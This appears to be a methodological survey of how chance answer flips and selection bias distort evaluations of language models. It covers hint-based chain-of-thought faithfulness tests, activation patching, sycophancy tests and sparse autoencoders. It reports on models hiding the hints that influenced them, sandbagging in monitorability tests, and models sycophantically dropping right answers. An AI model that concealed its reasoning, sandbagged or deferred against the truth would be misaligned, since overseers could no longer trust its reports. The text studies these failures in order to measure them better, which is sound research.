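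The test assumes that the hint caused every switch it keeps. Some switches would have happened anyway, and then the model has nothing to admit, so chance switches can make a model look less honest than it is. (The same goes for switches after pushback, when a user disputes an answer the model has already given.)

### Correcting for chance switches

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

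The Anthropic score does allow for chance. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score and describes it as the share of switches whose reasoning mentions the hint, divided by a factor $\alpha$ and capped at 1. Dividing by $\alpha$ makes sense if it is the share of switches that the hint caused.

One way to estimate such a factor is to look at switches the hint can't explain. Take questions with $n$ options on which the model's first answer wasn't the hinted one. Suppose that after the hint, a share $p$ of the answers move to the hinted option and a share $q$ move to one of the $n-2$ options that are neither the hinted one nor the original. If chance moves are equally likely to land on any option, the hinted option receives $q/(n-2)$ of them, so

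$$\alpha = 1-\frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}.$$

Suppose that on 1,000 four-option questions, 200 answers change to the hinted option and 80 change to one of the other two options. Those two get 40 each on average, so about 40 of the 200 switches to the hinted option are probably chance, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of the 200, the raw score is 25% and the corrected score is 31%.

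The assumption of equally likely options is only roughly true. The formula subtracts too little if the hint points to the right answer, because chance moves then favour the hinted option, or if a strong hint draws answers that would otherwise have moved elsewhere. Asking the question twice without a hint would measure chance moves more directly, but would miss any effect of adding text to the prompt. A neutral sentence of the same length as the hint would be a better control.

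Division also assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint when the switch was due to chance. But a model can remark on a hint and still reach the answer independently. If all 40 chance switches in the example mention it, only 10 of the 160 real ones do, which is 6%. In general, if $V$ is the raw score and $v$ the score on the switches the hint caused,

$$\frac{V-(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\;\le\; v\;\le\;\frac{V}{\alpha},$$

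with the lower limit never below 0 and the upper never above 1. The corrected score is therefore an upper bound.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds of this form for tests that ask each question many times with and without the hint. If the model gives the hinted answer at rate $p_1$ with the hint and $p_0$ without it, then $\alpha$ is replaced by $R=(p_1-p_0)/p_1$, the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused. The choice of bound can reverse the measured effect of training. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on a set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points with the upper bound and fell by 6.22 with the lower one.

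An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that the score is hard to interpret when hints have little effect. They told two models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. The score fell from 0.225 to 0.019 for one model and from 0.12 to 0 for the other, which suggests that their explanations became less faithful. But a separate measure, which compares how much each part of the prompt affects the answer with how often the explanation cites it as an influence, improved for both. Perhaps the models mostly did ignore the hints, and the answers that still changed did so by chance, so there was no influence to mention. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from mentioning hints they still used.

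Chance switches might also help explain Anthropic's finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer than faithful reasoning. The test counts most chance switches as unfaithful, and they happen on questions where the model's answer is uncertain and its reasoning may well be longer.

### Problems the model could solve without the hint

The problem is much worse when the hint gives the right answer to a question the model has just failed. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected switches this way. They gave two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics problems at temperature 0.7. When a model got a problem wrong, they asked it again, this time suggesting the correct answer but saying they weren't sure. They kept the cases where the model then answered correctly without referring to the hint in its reasoning, which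 left 185 for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

They then asked Llama the same problems again without the hint, and one fresh answer solved 59% of them.

In most of these cases, the first wrong answer was partly due to chance. The model then tried the problem again with the hint present and got it right. If it solved the problem without using the hint, its stated reasoning was faithful even though it didn't mention the hint.

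Given the 59%, the hint would account for only about 41% of the switches, or 76 of the 185, even if it made Llama answer correctly every time. The true share could be lower, because the researchers selected the 185 hinted answers for being right. Finding the hint's real effect would require fresh answers with the hint too. If 80% of those were right, for example, the hint would account for about $(80-59)/80=26\%$ of the right answers.

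Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that a switch doesn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem. They also looked at the problems that the models failed on two further tries without the hint, which left 47 of Llama's 185 and 20 of Qwen's 70. If every problem had the same 59% chance of success, Llama would have failed both tries on only about 31, so the set must mix fairly easy problems with hard ones. The stricter set is better evidence of inability, but three failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, by the rule in the previous section.

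These numbers don't apply to every hint test, because a model is much less likely to choose the hinted option by chance when that option is wrong. A chance match is even less likely in the examples in *CRoS* (2026), which use questions that the models first answered correctly and hints that name a specific wrong answer. In one example, the hinted answer is 0.24609375, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

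*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) deliberately uses hints that point to the correct answer. If the hint were wrong, anyone could tell from the answer alone that the model had followed it, because the model would rarely choose that answer unprompted. The paper compares one answer given with the hint and one given without it, both at temperature zero, so answers should switch by chance mainly when the model's top choices are nearly tied.

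### Twelve models and no correction

Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. For each question he picked a wrong option at random and pointed to it with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Each model answered every question once without a hint, at temperature zero, and he compared this answer with all six hinted ones.

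He doesn't correct for chance switches. His faithfulness rate is the share of switches with an acknowledged hint. Temperature zero should make chance switches rarer but doesn't rule them out.

One of the six hints gives a rough idea of how many switches happened by chance. It only reorders the options so that the target comes first. In 5,976 runs, the models switched to the target 186 times. Reordering should disturb the answers at least as much as a plain rerun, so about 186 is a plausible upper limit on chance switches for each of the other hints. The last column of the table shows the results with that many switches removed, on the assumption that the models didn't mention the hint in any of those runs.

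| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged | Acknowledged after removing 186 switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 50% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 59% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 80% |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 83% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 84% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 77% |

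The correction is largest for the weakest hint, because the same number of chance switches makes up a larger share of a small total. But it doesn't change Young's main pattern, which is that models are less likely to admit to following a professor or their own supposed earlier answer than to using a grader's key or a stolen one. The choice of judge affects the results more than chance does. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge for the figures above, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

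Chance also can't explain why Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 when the Anthropic study found 39%, because correcting his figure for chance would raise it and widen the gap. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment.

### Choosing questions by the size of the effect

Asking each question many times shows how much the hint shifts the model's answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) also restarts the model from different points in its reasoning to see where the shift occurs. But keeping only the questions on which a hint seemed to work still means selecting on a noisy result.

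Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* how this misled them at OpenAI. They measure *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of the reasoning, usually another model, can tell what influenced the behaviour. They collect 30 answers to each question with a hint or similar prompt and 30 without. At first they kept every question on which the target behaviour was more common with the hint. If a hint has no effect, nearly half of the questions will still pass this filter by chance. Requiring a statistically significant increase removes most of these, but the questions that pass have exaggerated effects.

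They correct for this with a split-sample estimate, choosing the questions using 18 of the 30 answers in each condition and calculating the score from the other 12. This changed the result of a test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly. Monitorability had appeared to drop late in training, which might have meant that the model was learning to conceal its reasons. From about training step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the new filter. By then the model was hardly sandbagging, and the old score mostly measured ordinary mistakes.

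A little selection remains, because Guan and colleagues also drop questions on which the 12 answers used for scoring show no increase. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead sets a threshold for whole test sets, reporting only those on which hints raised the overall rate of hinted answers by more than 5 points. An average over many questions is much less noisy than the result for one, so luck has less influence on which test sets pass.

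### Keeping only the correct answers

Using only questions the model initially answers correctly, as in the *CRoS* examples, reduces chance switches, but the result then describes only those questions. Sampling more answers per question doesn't change that. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied this kind of selection using edits instead of hints. They reviewed 18 papers on faithfulness and related topics and found that some included analyses restricted to correct answers, but they didn't try to estimate how common the practice is.

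Pan and Pan's own test uses arithmetic problems with several linked steps. Suppose the first step adds 3 and 5 and the second doubles the result, which gives 16. The edited version gives the first result as 12, so the answer should become 24. Let $C$ be 1 if the model solves the original problem, let $A$ be 1 if it solves the edited one, and let each be 0 otherwise. Pan and Pan treat $A = 1$ as a sign that the model follows the steps.

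A researcher who scores only problems with $C=1$ measures $E[AC]/P(C=1)$, where $E$ is the average over all problems. The rate for all problems is $E[A]$, and the selection gap $\Delta$ is the first rate minus the second. The covariance of $A$ and $C$ is $E[AC]-E[A]\,P(C=1)$, and dividing it by $P(C=1)$ gives exactly that difference, so

$$\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

This is pure algebra and requires no assumptions about how the model works. If solving the original tends to go with handling the edit, the covariance is positive and the filter makes the model look more faithful. Here is an example with ten problems:

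| | Handles the edit | Fails the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 4 | 2 |
| Original wrong | 1 | 3 |

The model handles 4 of 6 edits (67%) on the problems it solved, but 5 of 10 (50%) overall. The covariance is $0.4-0.5\times0.6=0.1$, and dividing it by 0.6 gives the 17-point gap. The gap also equals the share of problems the filter removes (40%) times the difference in $A$ between solved and unsolved problems (67% minus 25%). If the model solves every problem, the filter removes nothing and the gap is zero.

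Pan and Pan measured the gap for four models that made enough mistakes for the filter to matter:

| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Edits handled, all problems | Edits handled, originals right | Gap, in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 | 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 | 1.33 |
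| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 | 1.36 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of handling the edit after a right original answer with the odds after a wrong one. GLM-5.3 handled 299 edits and failed 216 after right answers, and handled 208 and failed 277 after wrong ones, so its odds ratio is $(299/216)/(208/277)=1.84$. Pooling the four models gives 1.70, which is far too large to attribute to chance with this many problems. Only the first two models have a significant gap individually. Without GLM-5.3, the pooled result is still significant but much weaker ($p=0.025$).

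In this experiment the model receives the edited problem without its earlier reasoning. $A$ is therefore its accuracy on a closely related problem, so it unsurprisingly correlates with accuracy on the original. This makes $A$ a questionable measure of faithfulness, but it doesn't affect the demonstration of selection, because the identity holds for any score that a researcher reports only for correct answers.

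### Difficulty or shortcuts

One of the two main explanations for why $A$ and $C$ might be correlated is *difficulty confounding*. The model is more likely to fail both the original and the edited version of a hard problem, so keeping only correct answers selects for easier problems.

To see how much of the gap goes with difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by $D$, the number of operations they could edit, and split the covariance in two:

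$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[A\mid D],E[C\mid D]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,C\mid D)\big].$$

The first part comes from differences between the groups, and the second from differences among problems in the same group. For GLM-5.3, the first part accounts for 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points, with a confidence interval from 27% to 69%.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to difficulty, so that figure isn't the share caused by difficulty. GLM-5.3 handled 92% of edits on problems with one operation and 38% on those with three, but 55% on those with eleven. Problems with the same number of operations can also differ in difficulty, so some of the remaining 57.2% may be due to difficulty. When the researchers instead grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share fell to 26.6%.

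The other explanation is *collider bias*. When two unrelated causes can produce the same result, looking only at cases with that result makes the causes appear related. Suppose a model relies on its written reasoning for half of the problems and, independently, has a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, for half of them. If it gets a problem right whenever it has either or both, it gets 75% right. It correctly answers every problem on which it relies on its reasoning, so these make up 50 of every 75 correct answers, or 67%. Selecting correct answers has raised apparent reliance on the reasoning by 17 points, even though all the problems are equally hard.

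When shortcuts produce right answers more reliably than the reasoning does, the filter has the opposite effect and makes the model look less faithful than it is. Pan and Pan calculate that the filter can even reverse a ranking in an extreme case where reasoning without a shortcut almost never succeeds. A model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time scores 50.4% after filtering, while one that does so 70% of the time scores 30.8%.

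The main experiments couldn't test this second explanation, because the researchers detected no use of shortcuts. They had planted a suggested answer in the problems, but their detector would miss a model that used a correct suggestion without saying so. In the run where they examined this, 72% of the suggestions were correct, so detecting no shortcuts doesn't rule out collider bias.

In a separate small experiment, they told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-v4-pro relied on it in all 12 problems that could reveal whether it had. In one, it worked out the right value in its reasoning but gave the stated value as its answer. A researcher who kept only correct answers would have discarded all 12, including the one where the reasoning and the answer plainly disagreed.

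### Scoring every item

The simplest remedy is to score the edited version of every problem, whether or not the model solved the original. This removes the selection whichever explanation is right. Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute. Pan and Pan gave more weight to correct answers on problems whose operation counts the filter had made too rare. This lowered GLM-5.3's score from 58.1% to 56.4% with one method and 55.5% with another, still well above its 50.7% score on all problems.

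Scoring every problem makes some results harder to interpret. If a model fails the original problem but gets the edited version right, it may have followed the steps or reached the answer by luck.

The bigger obstacle is that the remedy requires a correct answer for each edited problem. A program can calculate this answer in arithmetic, but a legal or medical argument with one premise changed may have no single right conclusion. In such cases, Pan and Pan advise researchers to state that their score covers only correct answers, and to report both scores whenever they can estimate both.

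People can also judge whether reasoning is faithful. FaithCoT-Bench, the benchmark that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, contains human ratings of reasoning on logic, mathematics, biology and general questions, including many cases where the answer was wrong. In the version they used, raters judged the reasoning faithful in 682 of the 789 cases with a correct answer (86%), but in only 963 of all 1,303 cases (74%). Keeping only correct answers would therefore overstate faithfulness by about 12.5 percentage points. The counts in the benchmark's original paper give a gap of about 9.5 points. But the raters could probably see whether each answer was right, which may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind wrong answers.

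## Looking inside the model only where its answer flipped

Interpretability researchers use flips to find where inside a model an answer went wrong. But most flipped answers take very little to change, so an intervention can restore the right answer without affecting whatever caused the mistake.

### Three ways to look inside

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a *hidden state*, a list of thousands of numbers. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by an output matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token.

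The *logit lens* applies this last step early. For a hidden state $h^{(l)}$ at layer $l$, it calculates

$$p^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U h^{(l)}\big),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result shows which token the model would choose if it stopped at that layer.

*Ablation* removes part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero, to see whether the answer changes. *Activation patching* copies activity from one run into another. The researcher saves the hidden states from the run that ended in the right answer, starts the other run, and overwrites some of its hidden states with the saved ones. If $M$ is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, the normalised patch score is

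$$\rho=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{wrong run}}}{M_{\text{right run}}-M_{\text{wrong run}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the lead, and 0 means it had no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that the score is useful only if the denominator isn't too small. The denominator is often too small for near-ties that flipped. The book also warns that a successful patch doesn't prove the patched part is the only cause, and recommends testing on held-out prompts and patching unrelated states as a control.

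Patching and ablation can also give different results. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that in some networks, patching any one of several parts changes the answer even though removing that part doesn't. Each part carries enough information to decide the answer, so the others make up for a missing one. A successful patch therefore can't show that the information passes through a single narrow point.

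### Rewordings that flip a mathematics answer

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) applied all three techniques to flips caused by harmless rewordings. They took 677 word problems from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and changed the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Three models answered both versions at temperature zero. The researchers counted only negative flips, so the flip rates don't show how much the rewordings lowered accuracy.

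For the first 60 flips of each model, they patched hidden states from the original problem into the reworded one, layer by layer. They also zeroed the attention or the MLP of each layer.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that flipped | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips restored by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Flips restored by zeroing an MLP in at least one layer | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

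Han and colleagues conclude that Llama's failures are localized, passing through a bottleneck that a patch can interrupt, while the other two models' failures are spread across the network. But they don't report a comparison with random patches, or how often the same patches and ablations spoil an answer that hadn't flipped.

The ablation results are the closest thing to a null baseline. Zeroing an MLP adds no information from the original problem, yet in Llama it restored slightly more correct answers than patching did. Llama's high patching rate may therefore show mainly that its answers to these problems are easy to change.

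Counting a flip as restored if zeroing the MLP works at any layer also inflates the totals. In Mistral, zeroing an MLP restored the answer at an average of 0.78 of the 32 layers per flip, or 2.4% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 2.4% chance at each layer would restore 55% of flips at one or more layers. The actual figure is 35%, because the successes cluster on certain problems.

Qwen's score of zero is suspicious for another reason. If the patch covered every token that differed and the two texts lined up token by token, patching the earliest layer would almost recreate the original problem, so nearly every flip should recover. The patch may have missed some of the differing tokens, or the texts may have been misaligned, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can take up different numbers of tokens. Either error could produce a zero even if the failures had a single location.

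Only the logit lens analysis included unflipped problems. In all three models, the two versions of a flipped problem began to predict different tokens about two layers earlier on average than the two versions of an unflipped one. The difference is small, since a random flipped pair diverged earlier than a random unflipped pair only 54% to 60% of the time. The researchers also didn't match the pairs on how close the original answer was to a tie. The gap between the two versions grew through the later layers of flipped problems, reaching 9.9 times the gap for unflipped problems at Mistral's last layer, but this is true almost by definition because a pair with different answers has to differ at the end.

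To test their classification, they tried to repair the flips by adding a correction to the hidden states. This restored 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. A gap as large as the one between Llama and Qwen would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The gap between Llama and Mistral is less likely to be chance, but it doesn't favour the bottleneck explanation, because Llama would also respond better to both patches and corrections if its wrong answers were simply easier to change.

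### What a random disturbance would restore

The margin model from the section on compression, in which an answer flips when a disturbance exceeds its lead, gives an idea of how many flips a meaningless patch could restore. In that section's example, with leads spread evenly from 0 to $10\sigma$, a random disturbance with standard deviation $\sigma$ flips about 40 of 1,000 right answers. Now add a second disturbance of the same size that has nothing to do with the first. It restores a share of the flips equal to

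$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx 29\%,$$

or about 12 of the 40. It also spoils about 28 of the 960 answers that hadn't flipped. A researcher who patches only the flips sees 12 repairs and none of the damage.

Trying many layers makes this worse. If 32 patches acted as independent disturbances, at least one would restore the right answer on 97% of the flips. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers have similar effects, but it would still be well above 29%. It would also be lower for word problems, where a disturbance can lead to another wrong answer.

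A rescue rate therefore means little without the rate for comparable patches that carry no relevant information and the rate at which the patch damages unflipped items. Some studies include such checks. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. The patch has to outperform two controls. One uses the same heads but takes their activity from a prompt with different random tokens, and the other uses an equal number of random heads from elsewhere in the model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why telling a model what not to write can backfire, patches 250 randomly selected prompts, half of them failures and half successes where possible. It also checks that the results stay the same when nothing is patched.

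### An intervention fixed before the test

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, ran the most careful test of this kind. They used AI-written rewordings of questions from ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, and read Qwen3-32B's answers from its scores for the four letters, so sampling did not affect the results. To patch an attention or MLP component, they subtracted its output on the reworded question from its output on the original, then added the difference to the reworded run.

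They first tested this on all the rewordings of questions the model had originally got right, and found no reliable benefit. They then examined one component, the attention output of layer 54, to see why. They scored each patch by how much it raised the right answer's lead in the reworded run and how much the reverse patch lowered it in the original run. Among rewordings the model still answered correctly, the average score was 0.38 where the rewording had reduced the lead and −0.40 where it had increased it, so the patch partly undid the rewording's effect in both cases. The two effects nearly cancelled over all items, where the average was 0.05, but among the failures it was 1.18. Failures come only from rewordings that reduced the lead, so a patch that partly undoes both increases and decreases appears to repair the model when researchers test it only on failures.

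The researchers then kept the component and the procedure unchanged and collected 250 new questions. The model failed on 27 of 621 rewordings, and the patch restored the right answer on 13 of the 27. The researchers also tried four random patches of the same size on each failure, and none of the 108 restored the right answer. Since the new questions had no part in choosing the component, circular analysis can't explain the result. But the sample is small. The researchers had set a minimum of 20 failed questions per type of rewording for firm conclusions, and the three types had 6, 10 and 11. Averaged over all the rewordings, the patch's benefit was again indistinguishable from zero.

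How impressive a rescue rate looks depends heavily on the control. Hu and colleagues used several:

| Patch | Failures | Restored | Control | Restored by control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the difference in layer 54's hidden state | 72 | 51.4% | Random direction, same size | 2.8% |
| Attention output, new questions | 27 | 48.1% | Random direction, same size | 0% |
| Attention output, options in four orders | 37 | 43.2% | Difference from another question with the same right letter | 6.8% |
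| Direction from a successful rewording of the same question | 44 | 75.0% | Random direction, turned by the same angle | 38.6% |

A random direction is an easy control to beat because few of a hidden state's thousands of dimensions affect the choice between four letters. In the experiment with 72 failures, random patches changed the right answer's lead by an average of 0.01, compared with 2.15 for the real patch. The random patches show that size alone isn't enough to produce the effect, but they don't resemble a disturbance that moves the answer. Differences taken from other questions are a stricter control because the model itself produces them.

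The experiment in the last row replaced part of the change that a failed rewording had made to the hidden state. Any replacement removes the harmful direction, which probably explains why random replacements did so well. About half of the 75% would therefore have occurred without any information from the successful rewording. In the same experiment, moving the direction from a failed rewording into a successful one spoiled 34.1% of the right answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. But at an earlier layer of Gemma 4 31B, random patches of the same size as the real ones spoiled many right answers.

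A patch taken from a run that ended in the right answer may also restore that answer just by transferring its letter, without repairing the step that went wrong. When the researchers reordered the options but pasted in the attention output from the old order, the model chose the letter from the old order in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with 8 without the patch. These patches were typically about five times as large as the usual ones, so they exaggerate the effect.

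### Repairs that new calibration data also make

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used a null baseline that needs no random directions. He converted image classifiers to 8-bit versions, the kind that run on phones, and counted every image whose predicted class changed. One conversion of ResNet 50 changed 4.07% of 7,854 predictions but lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points.

To find out which operation caused the flips, he kept one type of operation at a time at full precision and counted how many flipped images returned to their original class. The conversion also depends on 256 calibration images, which set the scale for rounding, so he converted each model again with 256 different images. This second conversion doesn't restore any operation to full precision, so any flips that disappear were due to the particular calibration sample.

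| Model | Change in accuracy, in points | Most effective operation | Flips it repaired | Flips repaired by new calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT tiny | −0.8 | Addition | 55% | 46% |
| ResNet 50 | −0.2 | Addition | 61% | 41% |
| MobileNetV3 | −13.8 | Multiplication | 61% | 31% |
| EfficientNet B0 | −59.7 | Convolution | 49% | 10% |

The last column shows that drawing new calibration images repairs almost as many of DeiT's flips as targeting addition does. Addition's rescue rate of more than half therefore doesn't establish that it causes those flips. Convolution in EfficientNet has the lowest rescue rate in the table but the strongest evidence of being a real cause.

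The baseline is high where conversion barely changes accuracy, because the flips there are mostly near-ties. EfficientNet's conversion changed 73% of all decisions, including many confident ones, and a new calibration sample rarely restores those. The margin model predicts that about 71% of the flips would disappear if the two conversions made unrelated errors. The baseline is lower than that even for DeiT and ResNet, so the two conversions must share a good part of their errors.

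Rane presents this analysis as exploratory. It compares the best of several operations with a single redraw, which favours the operation. A fairer comparison would use the best of several redraws, and DeiT's 9-point gap might then disappear.

He also tested up to 600 unflipped images per model. Keeping every operation at full precision repaired 96% to 99.5% of the flips and changed at most 0.5% of the other decisions, so the method works. But keeping only EfficientNet's sigmoid operation at full precision changed about half of the decisions that conversion had not changed, which the rescue rate alone would not show.

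### Answers dropped after an objection

Sycophancy tests have a similar problem. A model answers a question, the user objects, and the researcher counts how often the model abandons a right answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures yielding only on questions the model first got right, and useful correction only on those it first got wrong. In each group, correctness can change in only one direction, so every chance change in it counts towards the effect. In the first section's example, an unchanged model lost a fifth of its right answers by chance.

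In a conversation, the model can see its earlier answer, which may make it more consistent, so the baseline must also come from a conversation. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same question and answer to eleven models with and without the user's objection. The rest of the transcript was identical, including a final request to answer again. The effect of an objection is the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it.

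The baseline rate, at which models changed their answers when nobody objected, varied widely. On the hardest arithmetic problems, three models changed at most 1.1% of their answers, though fresh answers would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the baseline reached 26%. An uncorrected flip rate would count all of these changes as sycophancy.

Questions on which a model's answers are nearly tied exaggerate its sycophancy but don't account for all of it. Huang and Zhang first asked each of 240 moral questions 21 times to see how settled each answer was. When the user then expressed a fairly confident opposing view, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 25.5 percentage points more often than in the matched replay. The increase was 91.7 points on the ten questions where its earlier answers had been most divided, and 17.5 points on those where all 21 had agreed. Most questions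 had unanimous answers, and these questions produced about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

Regression to the mean appeared when the transcript contained an answer the model rarely gave. An opposing opinion then raised the rate of switching by 33 to 77 points in nine of ten models, and what the user said mattered little. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna dropped about 39% of these rare answers even when the user agreed with them. A test that starts from one right answer per question will include some right answers that the model rarely gives, and the model will tend to return to its usual answer.

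An objection could also help on arithmetic, where the researchers knew the right answers. When a user said "I don't think your answer is right", Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers at a rate 65 percentage points higher than right ones, mostly because it redid the calculation. When given an opposing opinion, Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones and usually showed no new working. A test limited to questions first answered correctly would exclude Sonnet's corrections.

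Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, advise reporting the two directions separately for this reason. They also sampled 20 answers per item, because a model that gives in 20% of the time may never do so at temperature zero. The results still depended on which items were included. Moving a formatting instruction from the objection to the question made one small Qwen model give in 14.3 percentage points more often on the 42 questions it had initially answered correctly, but 19.0 points more often on the 36 of those that a second model had also answered correctly.

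Another control compares answers with equal leads. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured both whether a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" changed the model's answer and how far it moved the model's preference. When the suggestion came before the question, post-trained models flipped less than their base versions, but they had started with larger leads, and the suggestion moved them no less. Writing only that B was one of the options produced between half and all of the movement that a professor's endorsement did, so much of the apparent deference came from mentioning the letter.

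When the same suggestion came after the model had answered, however, post-trained models abandoned 61% to 100% of their right answers. OLMo-2 did so on every question in the fifth where its lead had been largest, even though those answers were far from a tie.

### Screening for stable answers

These replays measured only what the models answered. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked inside three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and screened out unstable items first. They began with 2,476 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and medicine, and kept those that met four conditions:

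1. The model answers correctly when the user states no opinion.
2. It follows the right answer when the researchers swap its letter with that of each wrong option in turn.
3. It also follows the right answer when they swap the texts instead.
4. When the user endorses at least one of the wrong options, the model prefers that option to the right one.

If several wrong options passed the last test, the researchers used the one that shifted the model most.

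They also built a control in which the answer letter changes for a legitimate reason. They left the opinion out of the prompt and swapped the letters of two options, so that the right answer moved, for example, from D to B. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the final token's hidden state from the ordinary run into this control had almost no effect before layer 17. Patching it into the run with the user's opinion began to restore the original answer around layer 12. The change of letter alone can't explain this earlier effect, so the researchers attribute it to the opinion. They traced the effect to a small set of attention heads. Removing a few of them eliminated most of the sycophantic answers and barely lowered accuracy on prompts without an opinion.

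The screening makes this rescue more convincing, because a random disturbance is unlikely to overturn a strong shift towards the user's answer. But it also makes the damage look smaller, because the model's answer to every question in the analysis had already held up under six swaps and was unusually hard to disrupt. Accuracy on all 2,476 questions would be a better measure of harm. The findings also apply only to questions that the model answers reliably but gets wrong when the user disagrees. They don't cover questions where the model's answer is unsettled, which is where Huang and Zhang found the largest effects.

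In their option-order experiment, Hu's group screened out original questions that the model didn't answer correctly in all four option orders. This removed 12 of the 27 failures, but only about 13% of all the rewordings. The remaining failures were still unstable. Of 32 rewordings that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in only one, and none failed in all four. An explanation of why a particular rewording misleads the model would therefore usually hold for only one order of the options.

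Chen and colleagues ranked the heads by how well removing each one restored right answers, then removed them in that order. Unless they used separate questions for the two steps, the effect of removing them together will look somewhat too large. The heads' influence does seem to be real, though. When the researchers repeated the patching on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended questions, eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same. Two lists of ten picked at random from the 544 heads in those layers would share about 0.2 heads on average.

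Their result for objections that name no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", is less well supported. Only four of the top ten heads matched, and the researchers conclude that a different set of heads suppresses the original answer. They based this on patching activity from the model's first answer into its second. But when the model gives its second answer, it has seen its earlier reply as well as the objection. Some of these heads might be active whenever a model answers a second time. Patching from a replay with a neutral request in place of the objection would separate the effect of the objection from the effect of answering again.

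## Choosing sparse autoencoder features by outcome

Patching tests a part of the model the researcher has already picked. When researchers don't know where to look, they often search thousands of internal features for ones that behave differently on flipped items. In a search that large, some features will seem to matter by chance. Others do differ on flipped items, but only because they fire when the model is unsure.

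### From hidden states to features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's hidden state as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. For a hidden state $x$ it calculates

$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+W_{\text{dec}}z.$$

Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\sigma$ keeps it from going below zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that a feature adds to the hidden state, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. A common way to train the network is to minimise

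$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

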